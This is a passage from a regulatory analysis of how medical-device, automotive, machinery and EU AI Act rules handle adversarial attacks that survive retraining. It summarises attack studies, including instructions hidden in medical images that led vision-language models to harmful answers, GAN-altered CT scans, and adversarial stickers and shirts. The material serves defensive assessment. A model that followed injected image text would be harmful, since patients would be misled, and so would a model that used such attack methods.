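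Models that accept both images and text can also be attacked through instructions hidden in the images. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) hid written instructions in medical images, for example in lettering too faint for a person to notice. They ran 594 attacks on four general-purpose models: Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Reka Core. Hidden instructions could make all four give harmful answers about the images, and the researchers needed no access to the models' parameters. Newer models have since replaced these four, so the results are weak evidence of how often such attacks work today. Such attacks remain possible because a model that reads text in images for legitimate reasons may also follow instructions written there.

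Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025, *Communications Medicine*) measured an attack before and after a partial fix. Doctors wrote 300 short case descriptions, each containing one invented detail, such as a nonexistent disease or test. Six language models repeated or elaborated on the invented detail in 50% to 82% of cases. Adding an instruction to be careful reduced the average rate from 66% to 44%, and the rate for GPT-4o, the best of the six, from 53% to 23%. The fix was an instruction rather than training, but a device maker would face the same problem as with the scan reader, because the rate is still high after the fix. The attack needs no technical skill, and a typing error in a patient's record might have the same effect.

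The most troubling result for the scan reader is that altered scans can fool radiologists, its main safeguard. *CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) used a neural network to add lung tumours to CT scans or remove them. Three radiologists who did not know about the tampering diagnosed cancer in 99% of the scans with added tumours and judged the patient healthy in 94% of the scans with tumours removed. After they learned of the attack, the added tumours still fooled them 60% of the time and the removals 87% of the time.

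A second reading by a radiologist therefore protects against only some attacks. If the attacker has changed the pixels just enough to cause an error in the model's output, the tumour is still visible and the radiologist can find it. If the attacker has erased the tumour, the radiologist and the model both receive an image of what looks like a healthy lung. The maker has to state which of these attacks its safeguard covers. To guard against erasure, the maker needs signed images or a comparison with an untouched copy.

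### Devices built on generative AI

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that covers devices such as chatbots that advise patients. According to the agency's page on the paper, it is not guidance and sets no expectations for the evidence in future applications. It still goes further on attacks than the 2025 draft.

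The FDA is considering a series of benchmark tests before sale, followed by confirmation in clinical settings. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists ten elements for the benchmarks. One tests whether the device stays within its intended purpose under adversarial prompting, prompt injection, emotional manipulation and long conversations that drift off the subject. A device that refuses too many legitimate requests also fails. This is sensible because a developer can make almost any chatbot resistant to manipulation by having it refuse nearly everything.

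The paper also proposes that makers fix their test methods and acceptance criteria in advance. But if a maker fixes the exact attack prompts, it has a fixed-attack test, and if many companies share the same prompts, developers will end up training on them. Innolitics notes that the FDA lists contamination of public benchmarks by training data as a problem. The maker could instead fix who attacks, how much time and computing power they get, and what attack success rate counts as failure, leaving the testers free to write new prompts for each version.

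The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale if monitoring afterwards is stronger. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists the monitoring options as repeated benchmark tests, clinician review of samples and checks for declining performance. Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions, strongly favours this approach. It argues that a study before sale measures one version on one population, whereas monitoring can catch failures nobody could have predicted.

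That argument is reasonable for natural errors, which keep occurring at some rate and will eventually turn up in a sample. It is much weaker for attacks. Suppose clinicians review a random 1% of a device's outputs, and an attacker succeeds 20 times in a year. The chance that the sample contains even one of the attacked outputs is

$$1-0.99^{20}\approx 18\%$$

The reviewer would also have to recognise the output as wrong. For a known weakness, this kind of monitoring is a poor substitute for an adaptive test before sale.

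Many generative AI devices run on a model from another company, which may update it at any time. An update can undo the protection the device maker tested, or remove one weakness and introduce another. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA wants suggestions on how makers can detect and respond to such updates, for example through contracts and technical controls. If a maker can't prevent its supplier from changing the model, it can't tell which version its test results apply to.

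RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA took comments until 19 October and received more than 500. In August, Covington thought formal policy might be months or years away. Taylor reported that by October the agency had added a draft guidance on generative AI to its priority list for fiscal 2027.

### Retraining after approval

When a new attack appears, the maker will want to retrain the model on it and send the new version to hospitals. If the device has a 510(k), the maker needs a new 510(k) when the update could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or when it makes a major change to the intended use. If the device has premarket approval, the maker needs a supplement when the update affects safety or effectiveness.

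The FDA's 2017 guidance on software changes doesn't require a new filing for a change made solely to strengthen cybersecurity, provided it has no other impact on the software or the device. Encrypting a connection might qualify, but targeted training usually shouldn't, because it alters the model that reads every scan and can make it worse at its ordinary task, as it did with KataGo. The maker has to measure the new version's accuracy on ordinary scans before deciding whether to file.

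When a maker does file, the FDA asks for much less cybersecurity documentation if the change is unlikely to affect cybersecurity. One of its examples is a change to an algorithm that leaves the architecture, software structure and connectivity alone. Retraining fits that description, but targeted training is meant to change how the device responds to attacks, and it may make that response worse. The FDA says it will consider known security concerns whatever the type of change, so the maker would do better to submit the new attack test results without being asked.

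With a predetermined change control plan, a maker can avoid a new submission for each round of training. The maker describes future changes in its original application and can make them once the FDA authorises the plan. Covington notes that the FDA accepted the first such plans as early as 2020, before Congress had expressly authorised them. Under the FDA's final guidance of December 2024, a plan for an AI device has to describe the modifications, explain how the maker will develop, test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks. The modifications must not change the device's intended use.

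For the scan reader, the plan might allow retraining on new variants of the known attack class, with the same architecture and the same intended use. It could set these conditions for release:

- Sensitivity and false alarms on ordinary scans stay within stated margins, for each make of scanner.
- An independent team attacks the new version with a stated budget and succeeds less than 10% of the time.
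- The team starts at least one of its attacks from scratch.

If the new version fails any condition, the maker can't release it under the plan. The plan also wouldn't cover an attack from a different class that needs, say, a new model design or sensor, because the FDA never assessed that change. The plan's main advantage is that the FDA can agree on the adaptive test before anyone knows what the next attack will look like. The danger is that if a plan's only test replays the latest attack, the maker has permission to repeat the same mistake for years.

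The maker will have little time if the risk is uncontrolled. In its 2016 guidance on cybersecurity after sale, the FDA said it would not enforce certain reporting duties if nobody had suffered serious harm, the maker took part in a scheme for sharing threat information, and it informed customers within 30 days and fixed the vulnerability within 60. A maker without an attack team ready when the report arrives will be tempted to spend the 60 days on retraining and skip the adaptive test. Restricting the device first, for example by requiring a radiologist's confirmation, gives the maker time to retrain the model and run the test.

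### The European route

In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation covers the scan reader, and a separate regulation covers laboratory tests. For all but the lowest-risk devices, an independent organisation designated by a member state, called a notified body, checks the maker's evidence and issues the certificate. The Medical Device Regulation requires makers to develop software according to the state of the art, including in information security, and to set minimum requirements for the networks and security measures the device needs.

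It also requires them to reduce risks as far as possible without making the balance of benefit and risk worse. For a residual vulnerability, this is a more demanding starting point than a fixed limit on acceptable risk. The maker of the scan reader can't stop at an attack success rate of 5% just because that meets its own criterion. It has to show that another control would not help or would do patients more harm than good, for instance because further adversarial training would make the reader miss more tumours in ordinary scans.

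*MDCG 2019-16*, from the Medical Device Coordination Group of member states' authorities, is the main guidance on security. It tells manufacturers to build in security from the start, use several layers of defence and link the security risk assessment to the safety risk assessment. It also notes that excessive security can harm patients, for example by locking a doctor out of a device in an emergency. The guidance dates from 2019 and covers conventional software and networks, so it gives little help with attacks on what a model has learned.

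*MDCG 2025-6*, which the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group published with the AI Board in June 2025, explains how the device regulations and the AI Act apply to the same product. A device is generally high-risk under the AI Act if a notified body has to assess it and the AI is either the device itself or a safety component of it. The maker can combine the documents and tests for both laws in one file. Unlike the device regulations, the AI Act explicitly requires makers to deal with adversarial examples.

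If a notified body has assessed a device's technical documentation, it must also approve later changes that could affect the device's safety or performance. Targeted retraining could affect both, so the maker should agree with the notified body in advance on which tests a retrained version has to pass.

### When no patch will work

Sometimes a maker can fix a security flaw in devices that patients already use, at a price. In August 2017 the FDA approved new software for Abbott pacemakers that an attacker within radio range could have reprogrammed. About 465,000 patients in the United States had one. The update required a visit to a clinic, and past experience suggested that 0.003% of updates would leave the pacemaker completely unable to function. Had every patient received the update, that would have meant about 14 failed pacemakers:

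$$465{,}000\times 0.00003\approx 14$$

The FDA knew of no attacks that had harmed patients. It advised patients and doctors to discuss the update and did not recommend replacing the pacemakers.

Medtronic had no such option with its MiniMed 508 and MiniMed Paradigm insulin pumps. In June 2019 the FDA warned that someone nearby could connect to these pumps by radio and change their settings. An attacker could stop the insulin or deliver too much, which can cause dangerously low blood sugar. Medtronic could not adequately fix the pumps with a software update, so it recalled them and offered patients newer models. It had identified about 4,000 U.S. patients who might be using the recalled pumps. Here too, the FDA had no confirmed reports of harm, but it acted because the harm could be severe and nobody could remove the flaw.

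Medtronic first asked users to manage the risk of a related flaw. In 2018 it told owners of an optional remote control for some older pumps that an attacker could record and replay its signals to deliver extra insulin, and it explained how to switch the remote function off. In October 2021 it decided that the remote's risks outweighed its benefits and asked everyone to stop using it and return it. The FDA's condition that a user must be able to take over a risk looks sensible, since the 2018 notice protected only patients who read it and acted on it.

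Withdrawing the scan reader is right if new variants of the attack keep defeating the retrained model, the harm is serious and no control outside the model is good enough. The decision should be easier than with an insulin pump, because a hospital can switch the reader off and have radiologists read the scans. It will be harder in a hospital that bought the reader to replace radiologists it no longer employs.

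## Road vehicles and industrial machinery

The rules for road vehicles divide hazards by their cause, so a carmaker must first decide how to classify an attack that still works after adversarial training. Suppose a car uses a camera and a neural network to read road signs. Testers found a sticker that makes the network misread a stop sign, and the carmaker trained the network on pictures of such stickers. A redesigned sticker still works on some approaches to the sign. At least five documents could apply, and the carmaker can follow several of them without testing the new sticker.

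### Which document covers the sticker

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for vehicle electronics, covers malfunctions, such as a short circuit in the camera or a programming error. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how easily the driver or others could avoid it. The result is usually an automotive safety integrity level from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous development. If a car brakes for stop signs by itself, failing to stop at one would get such a rating whatever the cause. But a network that misreads a stop sign because of an adversarial sticker has not malfunctioned, because the software runs as its developers built it.

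ISO 21448 covers hazards from a function that works as designed but performs inadequately. Engineers look for triggering conditions, such as low sun or snow on a sign, that expose a weakness in the design. The standard excludes cybersecurity threats, so it covers a football club's sticker that happens to make a neural network misclassify a stop sign, but not a sticker designed to cause the same error.

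A sticker placed as a deliberate attack falls under ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for cybersecurity engineering in vehicles. According to ISO (2021), one of the standard's aims is to help engineers keep up with "evolving attack methods", and testing against a fixed set of attacks does little to help with that. UN Regulation 155 makes a similar process a legal condition of vehicle approval in the countries that apply it.

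ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, extends ISO 26262 to malfunctions of AI systems and ISO 21448 to their inadequate performance. It leaves hazard analysis to other standards. ISO considers it impossible to give detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low residual risk, because the uses of AI vary so much and the technology changes so fast. Each project therefore needs its own argument that its residual risk is low enough. The 2024 draft lists "robust learning" among the safety measures for training, and a carmaker might cite adversarial training under that heading. This would show that the carmaker did the training, but it wouldn't show that the attack had stopped working. ISO has had the document marked for revision since February 2026.

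When a sticker makes a vehicle misread a road sign, security engineers may regard the error as a perception problem, while perception engineers may exclude it because the attack was deliberate. The ISO/SAE 21434 file should cover the attack and the ISO 21448 file should record the underlying weakness, with both citing the same adaptive test. A reviewer can reasonably ask for both files. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) requires approval authorities to employ people who know automotive risk assessment, and it includes both standards among its examples of that knowledge.

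### Rating the sticker and retaining the risk

Under ISO/SAE 21434, an analyst rates the impact of an attack as severe, major, moderate or negligible. The safety part of this rating comes from ISO 26262, according to *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023). The analyst also rates the feasibility of each way of carrying out the attack as high, medium, low or very low, where "high" means little effort. The easiest way determines the rating for the whole threat, according to *Attack Feasibility* by the software company itemis. Training against particular attacks therefore can't lower the rating if an easy variant still works.

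One method that the standard accepts adds up points for the attacker's effort. On the scale it suggests, a total of up to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. An analyst might score the sticker like this:

| Factor | Inventing a sticker that works | Copying a published one |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to six months: 17 | Up to a day: 0 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Layperson: 0 |
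| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Opportunity | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | 24 (low) | 1 (high) |

An attack's rating rises from low to high as soon as someone posts a working design online, even though the car has not changed. Further adversarial training might add months to the work of inventing an adversarial sticker, but it does not make it harder to copy one that already defeats the retrained network.

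The analyst combines an attack's impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5, and the carmaker chooses how to treat the risk. It can avoid the risk by removing the automatic reaction to stop signs, or reduce it by checking what the camera detects against a map. It can also share the risk with a supplier or insurer through a contract, or retain (accept) it.

A carmaker that retains a risk records its reasons as a cybersecurity claim, which it then reviews as part of its ongoing work to monitor threats and manage vulnerabilities. For the sticker attack, a useful claim might be that it takes an expert several months and that nobody has published a working design. The company can check regularly whether this is still true. If someone publishes a design, the claim fails and the carmaker has to decide again whether to retain the risk. "We trained the network on known stickers" is a poor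 claim because it stays true even if new stickers work.

The claim also becomes part of the cybersecurity case, the security counterpart of the safety case. According to a presentation by Mackay (2021), the standard requires "a clear, comprehensible and defensible rationale" that the security is sufficient for a specific use and environment.

### Attacks on production cars

A feasibility rating needs evidence from real cars. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system. The researchers printed speed limit signs with changes designed to be hard for people to notice, and the signs consistently fooled the system in real driving conditions.

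A broader test was more favourable to carmakers. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four recent car models from leading brands in the United States. They rebuilt three published attacks that use stickers to hide a sign from the network. Because they had no access to the cars' software, they designed the stickers against two publicly available AI models and relied on the attacks also working on the cars. They drove each car past the signs at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure.

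Two of the cars could read stop signs and three could read 25 mph signs; one car could read both. Testing these five car-and-sign pairings with three attacks and two public models made 30 combinations, and the researchers ran each one three times. Only two combinations (6.67%) worked, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers, which had measured transfer between academic models. Both fooled the same car's stop-sign recognition in all three runs.

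One reason for the low figure may be that the cars remember signs. Wang and colleagues showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four models still acted as if the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a car, a sticker has to work at every moment when the camera might recognise the sign. A fake sign has to fool the camera only once. If the camera has *n* independent chances and the attack works with probability *s* each time, the chances of success are

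$$P_{\text{hide}}=s^n,\qquad P_{\text{fake}}=1-(1-s)^n$$

For *s* = 0.5 and *n* = 5, hiding a sign succeeds about 3% of the time and faking one about 97%. When Wang and colleagues took memory into account, they found that some attacks with reported success rates of roughly 50% to 90% could succeed 6.6% of the time or less, even when the attacker knew the model completely. An applicant should therefore measure attacks on the whole system and test fake signs as well as hidden ones.

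The 28 failures are weaker evidence of robustness than they appear. Nobody adapted the stickers to these cars, so the experiment is closer to a fixed-attack test, and three runs can easily miss an attack that works one time in five. The slow speed also gave the cameras a long time to recognise each sign. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but they count every sale by five brands after testing only one model from each of four. An authority deciding on the vulnerable car's stop-sign function would have to use the 100% success rate of the two stickers that worked, rather than the average.

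### Approval under Regulation 155

Under Regulation 155, an authority first certifies the carmaker's cybersecurity management system, for up to three years, and then approves each type of vehicle. Before approval, the carmaker must make an "exhaustive" risk assessment, take proportionate measures against the risks it finds, and test those measures sufficiently. The authority must refuse approval if any of this is missing. An attack that still works after adversarial training therefore does not automatically rule out approval, but a carmaker that tested only against the already known sticker attack would struggle to show that its testing was sufficient.

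UNECE lists threats that every assessment must consider. The one closest to a sticker on a stop sign is manipulation of the information that a sensor collects, for example by holding a magnet near a gearbox sensor. The only countermeasure listed for physical manipulation is to prevent and detect unauthorised access, which doesn't help when anyone can walk up to a road sign. In such cases the regulation requires another appropriate measure. For falsified driving data, UNECE suggests comparing several sources of information. This also suits the sticker attack, since a map can show that a junction has a stop sign.

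A carmaker would have a weak case for leaving road signs out of the assessment because they aren't part of the car. The regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from cyber threats to "electrical or electronic components", but the gearbox magnet doesn't connect to the car's electronics either, and the assessment must include "any other relevant risk".

The approval authority tests a sample of the security measures and concentrates on high risks, so the fix for a sticker attack may get no outside test if the carmaker rates the risk as low. A reviewer should check that rating before looking at the test results. The camera and its neural network may come from a supplier, but only the vehicle manufacturer can obtain the approval, according to the UK Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*. The carmaker therefore needs a contract that entitles it to the supplier's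 attack results.

After approval, the carmaker must report to the authority at least once a year and confirm that its measures are still effective. If a measure is targeted training, the carmaker can't honestly confirm this without a new adaptive test. If the report or the carmaker's response is inadequate, the authority can withdraw the certificate for the management system, and the carmaker may then lose its vehicle approvals.

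### Sending out a retrained network

A retrained network reaches cars as a software update, so UN Regulation 156 applies. The carmaker needs an approved process for managing updates and must protect each one from tampering. It must also assess whether the update affects an existing approval or requires an extension. itemis' *UNECE R156* explains that the carmaker uses an identification number called an RXSWIN to track the software that matters for approval. For updates sent over the air, the car must be in a safe state during installation, and a failed update must not leave it unusable.

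These controls check that the right software arrived intact, but not what the network has learned, so a correctly delivered update can still introduce a new weakness. Under Regulation 155, a carmaker must notify the authority of any modification that affects the vehicle's technical performance on cybersecurity. Targeted training is meant to affect that performance, so the carmaker has limited room to treat retraining as a routine bug fix that doesn't affect the approval. Once notified, the authority can accept the change or ask for further assessment, including another test report.

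ISO/PAS 8800 has a clause on retraining, revalidation, reapproval and redeployment. If adversarial stickers appear on real road signs before the carmaker has finished those steps, it can switch off the car's automatic reaction to signs in the meantime and rely on drivers, who can still read a stop sign with a sticker on it. The maker of the scan reader could similarly restrict its product.

### Driverless vehicles

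A fully driverless car has no driver to notice a road sign that its neural network misses. On 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The United Nations (2026) notified the countries in the underlying agreement on 30 July, and the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

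The UN regulation on automated driving systems relies more on safety management, a safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The manufacturer must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) lists cybersecurity among the required capabilities and says that an authority reviews the safety case. The system must also obey traffic laws and avoid collisions with safety-relevant objects.

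A sticker that makes a car run a stop sign undermines the manufacturer's claims about obeying traffic laws and avoiding collisions, whoever put it there. The manufacturer should therefore address any attack that still works after adversarial training in its safety case as well as in its Regulation 155 cybersecurity file. It will also have to propose the adaptive test and the attacker budget itself, much like an aviation applicant, because there are few fixed tests to follow.

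The drafters are still deciding which security problems manufacturers must report. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* records a proposal to make manufacturers report any threat to a safety-critical control computer, not only actual compromises. The change would help with adversarial stickers, which fool a computer without compromising it.

In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles, so under current practice no authority would review the safety case before sale. A parallel UN text also requires a safety case but applies only in countries that write it into national rules, as NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains. American developers can use UL 4600, a voluntary standard for the safety cases of autonomous products. It lists topics the safety case must address and calls for independent assessment, but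 sets no pass mark. It also calls for a security plan but leaves the details of security engineering to other standards, so a developer still needs something like the ISO/SAE 21434 rating for the sticker attack.

### Machinery behind a conventional safety function

A driverless warehouse truck has an advantage over a car because it can usually stop safely wherever it is. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, rates safety functions instead of whole machines. In the truck, a safety function might use a laser scanner, a controller and a brake to stop it before it hits anything. A safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4 sets how reliable the function must be and how rigorously engineers must develop it.

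| Level | Chance of failure when needed, if needed at most once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, if needed more often |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The builder can't credibly claim any of these levels for the network that recognises workers while the patterned jacket still fools it, because failures caused by an attack have no stable rate. The builder can claim one for the laser scanner, because it reacts to any obstacle and fails mostly through faults that engineers know how to count. The builder can let the network drive the truck and rely on the scanner to stop it.

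An attack then changes how often the truck needs the scanner. If the network misses a worker by accident once in ten years, the builder would use the first column of figures in the table. If somebody wears the jacket every day, the second column applies. The harm still has a ceiling, because a collision can happen only if the scanner has also failed. Suppose the scanner has at most 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, the upper limit for SIL 2, and the truck runs for 4,000 hours a year:

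$$10^{-6}\times 4{,}000=0.004$$

This allows about one collision in 250 years, even if the network misses every worker. The estimate assumes that the scanner covers the truck's whole path, that the jacket doesn't affect it, and that somebody repairs it after the first collision. It also assumes that staff leave the scanner on, which is less likely if it keeps stopping the truck for stray packaging.

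ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, covers this arrangement. It distinguishes AI inside a safety function from AI-controlled equipment that a conventional safety function keeps safe. The scanner moves the truck's network from the first category to the second, so the builder has much less to prove about it. TR 5469 also classifies AI technology by how far existing safety standards can apply to it. Those standards are sufficient for Class I, but a deep network with a known surviving attack would be unlikely to qualify. TR 5469 is a technical report, so it gives guidance but sets no requirements.

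IEC 61508 calls for a security threat analysis when malicious action is reasonably foreseeable. A builder can hardly call an attack unforeseeable after its own testers have found it.

The TS 22440 series will develop TR 5469 further. According to BSI, the British standards body, its scope still covers the use of conventional safety functions and also includes general considerations on how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system. The series is incomplete. Voting on a committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026.

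The scanner would not solve the carmaker's problem because it can detect a stop sign's post but can't tell what the sign means. A car that stops for every doubtful object on a motorway also creates a new hazard.

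## The EU AI Act's robustness duty and its standards

The EU's AI Act covers high-risk AI systems in many sectors and names adversarial examples in the law itself, whereas most sector rules leave them to guidance. Suppose a company sells a camera system that recognises employees as they arrive and records their attendance. A shirt with a certain printed pattern makes the system record the wearer as somebody else. The company trained the model on pictures of such shirts, but a redesigned pattern still works on 5% of attempts. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisor, describes a similar attack in its cybersecurity guideline for high-risk systems.

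### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their life. Nolte and colleagues distinguish robustness, which concerns accidents, from cybersecurity, which concerns attacks, and the Act words the two duties differently. A system must be "as resilient as possible" against errors and faults, for example through backup or fail-safe plans. It must also be resilient to attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter its use, outputs or performance, and the technical solutions must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks".

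Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires technical solutions for AI-specific vulnerabilities to include, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks. It lists poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and model flaws.

If a band's logo on a shirt happens to confuse the attendance system, the Act therefore treats that as a robustness problem, but if the shirt was designed to confuse the system, it is a cybersecurity problem. The wording is stricter for the accidental case, which is odd because an attacker can repeat the error at will.

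Separating robustness from cybersecurity also affects measurement. The paragraph of Article 15 that directs the European Commission to encourage benchmarks covers accuracy and robustness but doesn't mention cybersecurity. If robustness excludes deliberate attacks, the Commission has no clear instruction to support a benchmark for the printed-shirt attack.

AESIA's reading of "third party" includes legitimate users who exploit a system for purposes its provider never intended, and insiders who act outside their role. An employee who wears the shirt would therefore count as a third party, despite being an authorised user of the building.

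### Whether a surviving attack breaches the duty

Lawmakers evidently expected some AI systems to reach the market with known limits. Read alone, the requirement to be resilient seems to exclude a system if the company knows of an attack that alters its output. But Article 15 requires an appropriate level of cybersecurity, and it refers to detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling attacks as well as preventing them. The first four would have little purpose if every system had to prevent every attack. Article 13 also requires the instructions for use to describe known circumstances that may affect the expected level of cybersecurity.

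Nolte and colleagues likewise conclude that the Act doesn't require full protection against an attack. The appropriate level of protection depends on the system's intended purpose, the state of the art and the acceptable residual risk.

A 5% success rate can therefore be lawful in one product and unlawful in another. An employee who wears the shirt on 220 working days a year would get about 11 false records:

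$$220\times 0.05=11$$

A supervisor could find and correct most of the incorrect records by comparing them with the staff rota. The same attack success rate would be much harder to defend for a scan-reading system that dismisses scans without a human check.

The state of the art can count for or against the provider. If no known training method stops the whole attack class, failing to stop it is weak evidence of a breach. But developers have known for years that tests using fixed attacks make defences look stronger than they are, so a provider that only retests the original adversarial shirt has not tested to the state of the art. The provider also cannot rely on the limits of training if an affordable control outside the model would prevent most of the harm.

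Article 9 requires providers to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they have defined in advance. The attendance company therefore has to decide what attack success rate it will accept before it knows the result. This is useful, but the Act lets the company choose the number and doesn't fix the attacker budget. Meeting a 5% limit shows little about robustness if the tester had only one afternoon and three shirts to work with.

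The system must perform consistently throughout its life, so the company can't rely on its old test once someone publishes a more effective adversarial shirt. It may want to retrain the model, but a change that affects compliance and that the provider didn't plan in its original assessment is a "substantial modification" and requires a new conformity assessment. As with the FDA's change control plans, the company would do well to use its first application to describe future retraining and the adaptive test that each new version must pass.

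### Presumed conformity

A provider can follow a harmonised standard rather than argue from the word "appropriate" alone. If the Commission has published the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that the system meets the requirements the standard covers. An authority can still challenge the presumption with evidence, and Article 82 lets it order the provider of a compliant system to deal with a risk to health or safety.

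The standard may also determine whether anybody outside the company checks the work. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, lets manufacturers of products that contain high-risk AI keep the option of assessing themselves by following harmonised standards, where the product's own law allows it. A weak test in the standard could then be the only attack test before sale, with no notified body to ask for a better one.

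Article 42(2) offers a second route to a presumption of conformity, through a certificate from a scheme under the EU's Cybersecurity Act. The presumption applies to Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, and only so far as the certificate covers them. The first such scheme, EUCC, builds on the Common Criteria. A certificate might establish that the attendance system keeps intruders out and protects its stored data, but the person in the printed shirt misleads the model without breaking in. The reviewer therefore has to check whether the certificate's scope includes such inputs. Article 42(2) creates no presumption about robustness, so the case of the band's logo would need separate evidence.

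The Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for products with digital components, provides a third route. A system that meets those requirements counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15, under the same "so far as" limit. This may be the hardest route for the attendance company. The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers, where applicable, to sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, meaning those an adversary could use effectively in practice. The company could hardly deny that a shirt that works once in twenty attempts exploits such a vulnerability. This route is unavailable for the scan reader, the car and certified aircraft equipment because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes them.

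### The draft standard for attacks

*Artificial intelligence* (prEN 18282), a draft from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, is the candidate harmonised standard for attacks on models. Its stated scope includes "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves its goal for a given vulnerability. For the attendance system, the goal might be to prevent any printed shirt from changing whom it records. An objective criterion would let two reviewers with the same test results reach the same decision.

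The draft has the right parts for this. It links each threat to a vulnerability and a measure, and then requires testing. The clause on adversarial testing covers the choice of relevant attacks, the design of the test and assumptions about the attacker's knowledge. Separate clauses cover what should trigger tests during the system's life and the acceptance criteria.

These criteria probably do not include pass marks. They share a page with two other kinds of testing and the start of the documentation chapter, which leaves little room for limits suited to face recognition, medical imaging and credit scoring. Providers will probably have to set and justify their own. Knowledge is the only element of an attacker budget with its own heading, so a reviewer should ask separately about time, computing power and whether the tester adapted the attack after adversarial training.

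CEN-CENELEC define an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation". A provider relying on this definition, or on EASA's similar description of evasion, could leave the boldly printed shirt out of its tests. CEN-CENELEC's term "model evasion" is broader and covers any attack that alters a system's correct behaviour on specific inputs or classes of inputs.

The definitions also classify measures by their purpose. A "detect" measure, for instance, is one "intended to identify" attacks, so a detector that misses every adversarial shirt still meets the definition. Evidence that a measure works therefore has to come from the tests.

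Two of the draft's principles apply to residual vulnerabilities. The first is that not every cybersecurity risk can be eliminated, and that the aim is "proportionate, evidence-based mitigation". The second lets a provider use alternative measures where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", if the provider justifies them in the technical documentation. This helps a company that replaces another round of training with a check by a supervisor. It would be a weak justification for skipping an adaptive test, since the company can pay someone to design new adversarial shirts.

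CEN-CENELEC submitted the draft standard to public enquiry on 7 May 2026, more than eight months after its target date of 27 August 2025. The mid-2026 catalogue entry gives a publication date of 12 January 2027 and marks the document as not harmonised. Publication alone would not create a presumption of conformity, because the Commission must also cite the standard in the Official Journal.

### Two documents that providers can use now

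ETSI adopted *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223) as a European standard on 8 December 2025, and national bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it. Following the standard gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act, and its entry in the Estonian catalogue lists no associated EU directive or regulation. The AESIA guideline isn't binding either. AESIA wrote it to help providers until harmonised standards are available.

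| Subject | ETSI EN 304 223 | AESIA guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance to attacks | Developers and operators must design systems to withstand them | Providers match each vulnerability with controls, including training on known attacks |
| Testing | Developers must test systems before release | A red team attacks the model, and automated tests can replay known attacks |
| Independence | Independent testers recommended | Audits may be internal or external |
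| Updates | New security tests recommended after major updates | All applicable measures apply again |
| Attacks without a full fix | Developers must tell operators, who must tell end-users | Instructions describe the risks and controls |
| Pass mark for attacks | None | None |

ETSI don't say which attacks a system must "withstand" or how often, although the word suggests a required result. The testing provision requires a test as part of a security assessment but sets no passing result. The attendance company could run a fixed-attack test, record an attack success rate near zero and claim to have met both provisions. ETSI leave the detail to companion documents, including a specification for assessing conformance and their report on testing techniques, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security Testing of AI* (2024).

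ETSI is stricter about disclosure. A developer that can't resolve a threat must tell the system's operator, who must then tell end-users. This helps a hospital decide whether a radiologist should read every scan. The attendance system's end-users include the employees who might wear the shirt, so their notice should leave out the shirt's pattern.

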